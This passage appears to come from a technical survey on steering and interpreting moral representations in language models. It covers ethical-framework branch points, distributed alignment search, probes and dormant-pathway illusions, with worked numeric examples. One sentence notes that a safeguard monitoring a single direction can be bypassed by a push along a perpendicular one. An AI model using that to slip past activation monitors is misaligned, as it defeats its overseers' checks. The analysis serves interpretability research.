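Clark combines flips of these kinds into a single score and concludes that gradient training finds controllable directions that simpler extraction misses. AntiPaSTO scores 31.2, prompting scores 4.5 and the vector scores 0. The last column makes that conclusion doubtful, because the intervention flipped a larger share of the control answers than of the honesty answers. Much of what it changed therefore had nothing to do with honesty. In an example run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, raising the steering coefficient from $-1$ to $+1$ increased the honesty score by 0.8, the arithmetic score by 1.0 and the arbitrary preferences score by 1.6.

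The vector is a poor baseline too. It flipped no answers, which suggests the push was too weak rather than in the wrong direction. Results also varied with the random seed and the model. After extra tuning, Gemma-3-12B reached a score of 43.9, but Llama-3.1-8B never got above 9.4.

### Branch points between two ethical frameworks

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) wanted to control whether a model judges everyday dilemmas from a utilitarian or a deontological standpoint, and they used the output vocabulary to decide where to intervene. First they trained a probe on each attention head and kept the heads whose probes predicted moral labels for both frameworks. Then they looked for units in the feed-forward networks whose input weights align with the model's output vector for the name of one framework. A layer counts as a branch point if the two frameworks share heads there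 but mostly have different units. To favour utilitarianism, they blocked the signal from the shared heads to the deontology-specific units.

The score is the probability of "utilitarianism" divided by the combined probability of "utilitarianism" and "deontology", measured at the words "From a" in the answer. The table gives the average score over 495 dilemmas from a Reddit forum.

| Model | No intervention | Deontological units blocked | Utilitarian units blocked |
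|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

Five of the six shifts were as intended. In Vicuna, blocking the deontological units made the model less utilitarian, so Vicuna's units can't be as specific as their labels imply.

For finer control, Yuan and colleagues recorded hidden states during the two kinds of blocked run and extracted a pair of directions, $u$ for utilitarianism and $d$ for deontology. Their method subtracts each set's average first, so it discards the mean difference altogether. It looks for directions along which the states vary a lot in one kind of run and little in the other. With $a = d - u$ and requested weights $\alpha_U$ and $\alpha_D$, they edit the state at each generated token:

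$$h' = h + \frac{c - a^\top h}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a, \qquad c = \frac1k\log\frac{\alpha_D}{\alpha_U}$$

Here $k$ is a fixed scale. Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every state, but this edit sets $a^\top h$ to $c$, regardless of its previous value. When the user asks for equal weights, $c$ is zero and the edit is the same as ablating $a$.

In LLaMA-2, the measured share stayed within 5 percentage points of the requested one at all eleven settings. In Vicuna, it missed by up to 13.7 points. Yuan and colleagues also computed directions from prompts that name a framework, as most contrastive studies do, and edited at the same branch points. With those directions, LLaMA-2 missed its target by up to 61 points. The states from the blocked runs presumably worked better because the model's output had already shifted in those runs.

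Yuan and colleagues chose the units by their alignment with the framework's name and then measured how probable that name became, which is a narrower outcome than a moral verdict. A model can name a framework without reasoning by it, so part of the success may be limited to making the word more likely. Yuan and colleagues also report a human evaluation that supports the method. But Xu and Sun scored the reasoning in the answers and found that steering vectors for the two frameworks had nearly the same effect.

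### Exchanging one variable between prompts

Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a hypothesis about what variable the model stores and where. For the wallet stories, the hypothesis might be that the hidden state at the full stop after the story stores whether the act was acceptable, and that later layers combine this with the question.

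The experimenter starts with a base prompt, "She found a wallet and kept it. Was this acceptable?", and a source prompt about a woman who found a phone and returned it. If the hypothesis is right, copying only the acceptability variable from source to base should change the answer from "No" to "Yes", although the base prompt still describes her keeping the wallet. If the base question is instead "Was this wrong?", the answer should change from "Yes" to "No". A subspace that merely favours the word "Yes" will fail on the second question.

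Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the hidden states at the full stop in the base and source runs, and let $R$ be a matrix with $k$ perpendicular rows of length one. The rows span the subspace that supposedly holds the variable. The exchange replaces that part of the base state and leaves the rest alone:

$$h' = h_b + R^\top R\,(h_s - h_b)$$

The model then finishes its computation from $h'$. Gradient descent adjusts $R$, with the model's weights held fixed, to minimize $-\log P(\text{predicted answer})$ averaged over many pairs of prompts. Afterward, the experimenter counts how often the exchange gives the predicted answer on pairs not used in training.

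A numerical example shows why the pairs have to vary. Suppose the state has two coordinates. The moral coordinate, $x$, is 0 for "kept" stories and 3 for "returned" stories, and the formality coordinate is 2 for formal stories and −1 for informal ones. The verdict score for "acceptable" is $V = 2x - 3$, and a positive score means "Yes". The table gives $V$ after an exchange along each of three candidate directions.

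| Base story | Source story | Predicted | $(1, 0)$ | $(0.8, -0.6)$ | $(0.8, 0.6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, formal | Returned, informal | Yes | 3.00 | 3.72 | −2.04 |
| Kept, informal | Returned, formal | Yes | 3.00 | −2.04 | 3.72 |
| Kept, formal | Kept, informal | No | −3.00 | −0.12 | −5.88 |

If every returned story in the training set were informal and every kept one formal, the search would choose $(0.8,-0.6)$ over the true moral direction, because $(0.8,-0.6)$ produces the predicted answer more confidently. Pairs whose two stories have the same acceptability, like the last one, correct this by penalising a subspace that carries formality into the verdict.

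The search need not return the mean difference. If the verdict is linear in the hidden state with gradient $g$, an exchange along $\hat g = g/\lVert g\rVert$ changes the verdict by $(g^\top\hat g)(\hat g^\top\Delta) = g^\top\Delta$, where $\Delta = h_s - h_b$. Copying the entire state produces the same change, so the search tends toward the readout gradient if the model's own verdicts follow the hypothesis. It also needs no steering strength, since the source prompt supplies the value. If $k$ is as large as the hidden state, the exchange is ordinary activation patching and can't show which part of the state holds the variable.

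### A shared endorsement subspace

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* makes the broadest causal claim about moral representations. It reports that the moral signal its 13 models causally use lies in the shared endorsement subspace. Directions for different moral systems can replace one another there, but how well depends on the target system. Steering within the subspace changes a model's endorsement and its emphasis on particular frameworks at comparable rates, and the model still reasons with several frameworks.

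If several directions in the subspace can change the verdict, a safeguard that monitors only one of them will miss a push along another that is perpendicular to it.

Probes alone make ethical frameworks seem more divided, as if they occupied fairly separate subspaces. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes for five ethical frameworks in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Probes for deontology partly transferred to scenarios about virtue, but probes for commonsense morality failed badly on justice. Xu and colleagues also found that the probes partly depend on surface features of the benchmark's templates, which would make them transfer poorly regardless of what the model does with the moral content.

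Substitution is better evidence than a probe's transfer about whether the model uses a direction. It is not conclusive, because several directions would be just as interchangeable if they all activated the same pathway to the answer that the model does not normally use.

### A failed direction and a useful hidden state

When a direction doesn't steer the output, the hidden state may still contain the information needed for a correct output. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives an example from grammar. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. A model that picks the nearest noun gets only the first sentence right. The tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B chose the right person in only 25% of questions about sentences like the second, below the 50% expected from guessing, while a linear probe on its hidden states was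 right in 90%.

Steering along the probe's direction had no effect, but activation patching about ten layers later improved the answers to questions like the one about John's promise by 0.37. Someone who had tried only the probe direction might have concluded that the model has the information but never uses it. In the untuned models, the best layer for patching was the same as the best layer for the probe, so Lu and colleagues suggest that tuning moved the point at which the information can affect the output.

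The patch replaces a whole state and also acts at a later layer, where the state may already contain the answer, so the comparison changes two things at once. The probe is also doubtful, because when Lu and colleagues tested it on verbs absent from its training data, it passed for sentences of this kind only in the 14-billion-parameter model. In the small model, the probe may have learned that "promised" goes with one label, and a direction for a particular verb would be unlikely to change the model's answer about who leaves. The benchmark is also small, with 48 sentences. None of this weakens the narrower point that a null result for one direction doesn't extend to the state it came from.

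Conversely, a direction can steer a model even where a decoder finds nothing. Nadaf studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as giving the opposite of a word. Each vector is the difference between the mean hidden states of prompts with and without solved examples. Nadaf steered six models on 12 tasks and separately applied the logit lens to the unsteered prompts to see whether the right answer was among the ten most likely words at any layer. With a threshold of 10% accuracy for both tests, steering worked and the lens failed in 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, while the opposite occurred in only three.

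The lens detects only what the model's output weights can turn into the right word, so it is a stricter decoder than a trained probe. A small nonlinear network could recover the answer in five of the 10 cases. Nadaf argues that the vectors encode an instruction to perform the task rather than the answer. This fits the finding that steering worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the answers became readable around layers 28 to 32. A moral direction could likewise alter verdicts by changing which considerations the model weighs, without making "acceptable" any more readable at the layer where it acts.

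### Dormant pathways

Choosing directions by their effect can also mislead, because exchanging activations along a subspace can change the output as intended by activating a pathway that is dormant when the model runs normally. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

Two coordinates are enough to produce the effect. Let $x$ be 1 for returned wallets and 0 for kept ones, and suppose later layers ignore it. Let $z$ be 0 in every story, though the verdict score would rise by 6 for each unit of $z$. The model must then reach its verdict through some other token or layer, because nothing it uses here differs between the stories. Copying the whole state from the returned-wallet story into the kept-wallet story changes only $x$, so the verdict stays the same.

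Now exchange only the component along $r = (0.71, 0.71)$. The two states differ by $\Delta = (1, 0)$, so the component along $r$ differs by 0.71, and the exchange adds $0.71\,r = (0.5, 0.5)$ to the kept wallet's state. The coordinate $z$ rises to 0.5 and the verdict score rises by 3. In general the change is

$$(g^\top r)(r^\top \Delta)$$

which can be large even when $g^\top\Delta$ is zero. The direction combines a coordinate that varies but has no effect with one that has an effect but never varies. Among all directions in this plane, $r$ has the largest effect, so training on the output would find exactly this one.

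Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a real model. They also linked the mechanism to factual recall, where earlier work had found that the best layers for editing a fact don't match the layers where it appears to be stored.

The paper does not reject subspace methods, and its abstract describes a case where one succeeds. The case involves sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where earlier work had already traced which parts of the model carry the relevant name. The paper counts this independent knowledge as part of the evidence that a subspace is faithful.

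Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected to the definition in 2024. They argued that reasonable explanations can count as illusions under it, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the subspaces were trained and tested. The first point has some merit, because two classes of story nearly always differ in ways that later layers ignore, so almost any direction between them has an idle component. That component is a problem only if the exchange has an effect that copying the whole state does not. The objection also matters less to someone who wants to control a model than to someone who wants to explain it, provided the side effects are acceptable.

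When a direction is used to explain the model's verdict, the most direct check is to compare the effect of patching along that direction with the effect of patching the whole state. If the exchange along $r$ moves the verdict by 3 and the full patch doesn't move it, the effect doesn't come from a difference that the model uses at that point. The comparison can mislead when the full patch contains two changes that cancel, so it helps to exchange the parts of the direction separately. In the example, exchanging $x$ alone or $z$ alone doesn't change the verdict.

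Natural-range checks catch the problem only if they cover the whole state. After the exchange, the component along $r$ has the same value as in the source story, so a check along $r$ alone would find nothing unusual, even though the coordinate $z$ is at 0.5, a value that no story produces.

Ablation can mislead in a similar way. Removing $r$ from the returned wallet's state $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$, which lowers the verdict score by 3, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the verdict needs the direction. Removing the mean difference, here $(1, 0)$, correctly leaves the score unchanged. Testing on new prompts rules out directions that fit accidents of the training set, but a direction that acts through a dormant pathway can still transfer perfectly, since $x$ tracks the same distinction in every new story and later layers still respond to $z$. Changing the question or the answer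 format is more informative, because a pathway that bypasses the usual computation may not respond correctly to "Was this wrong?"

A mean-difference direction $m$ has some protection. At its natural length, a push along $m$ changes the verdict by about $g^\top m$, which is also the average effect of copying whole states from one class to the other at that token. The protection weakens when the push is longer than the natural difference or covers more tokens. Both were often true in *Echoes of Deeds*. In the models where the push could be compared with adding good deeds to the prompt, the standard push had the same effect as adding between 1.5 and 8.7 of them, with a median of 2.8.

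The smallest OLMo model in that study may be a real case of the problem. Its probability of choosing the most moral option differed by only 0.1 percentage points between good and bad histories, yet steering changed its log-odds significantly in both directions. Steering apparently influenced the choice through a mechanism that written histories hardly affect. In Gemma-2-9B, the difference between histories was 15.4 percentage points. Removing the direction from the model's activations on prompts with a good history would test whether that difference depends on the direction.
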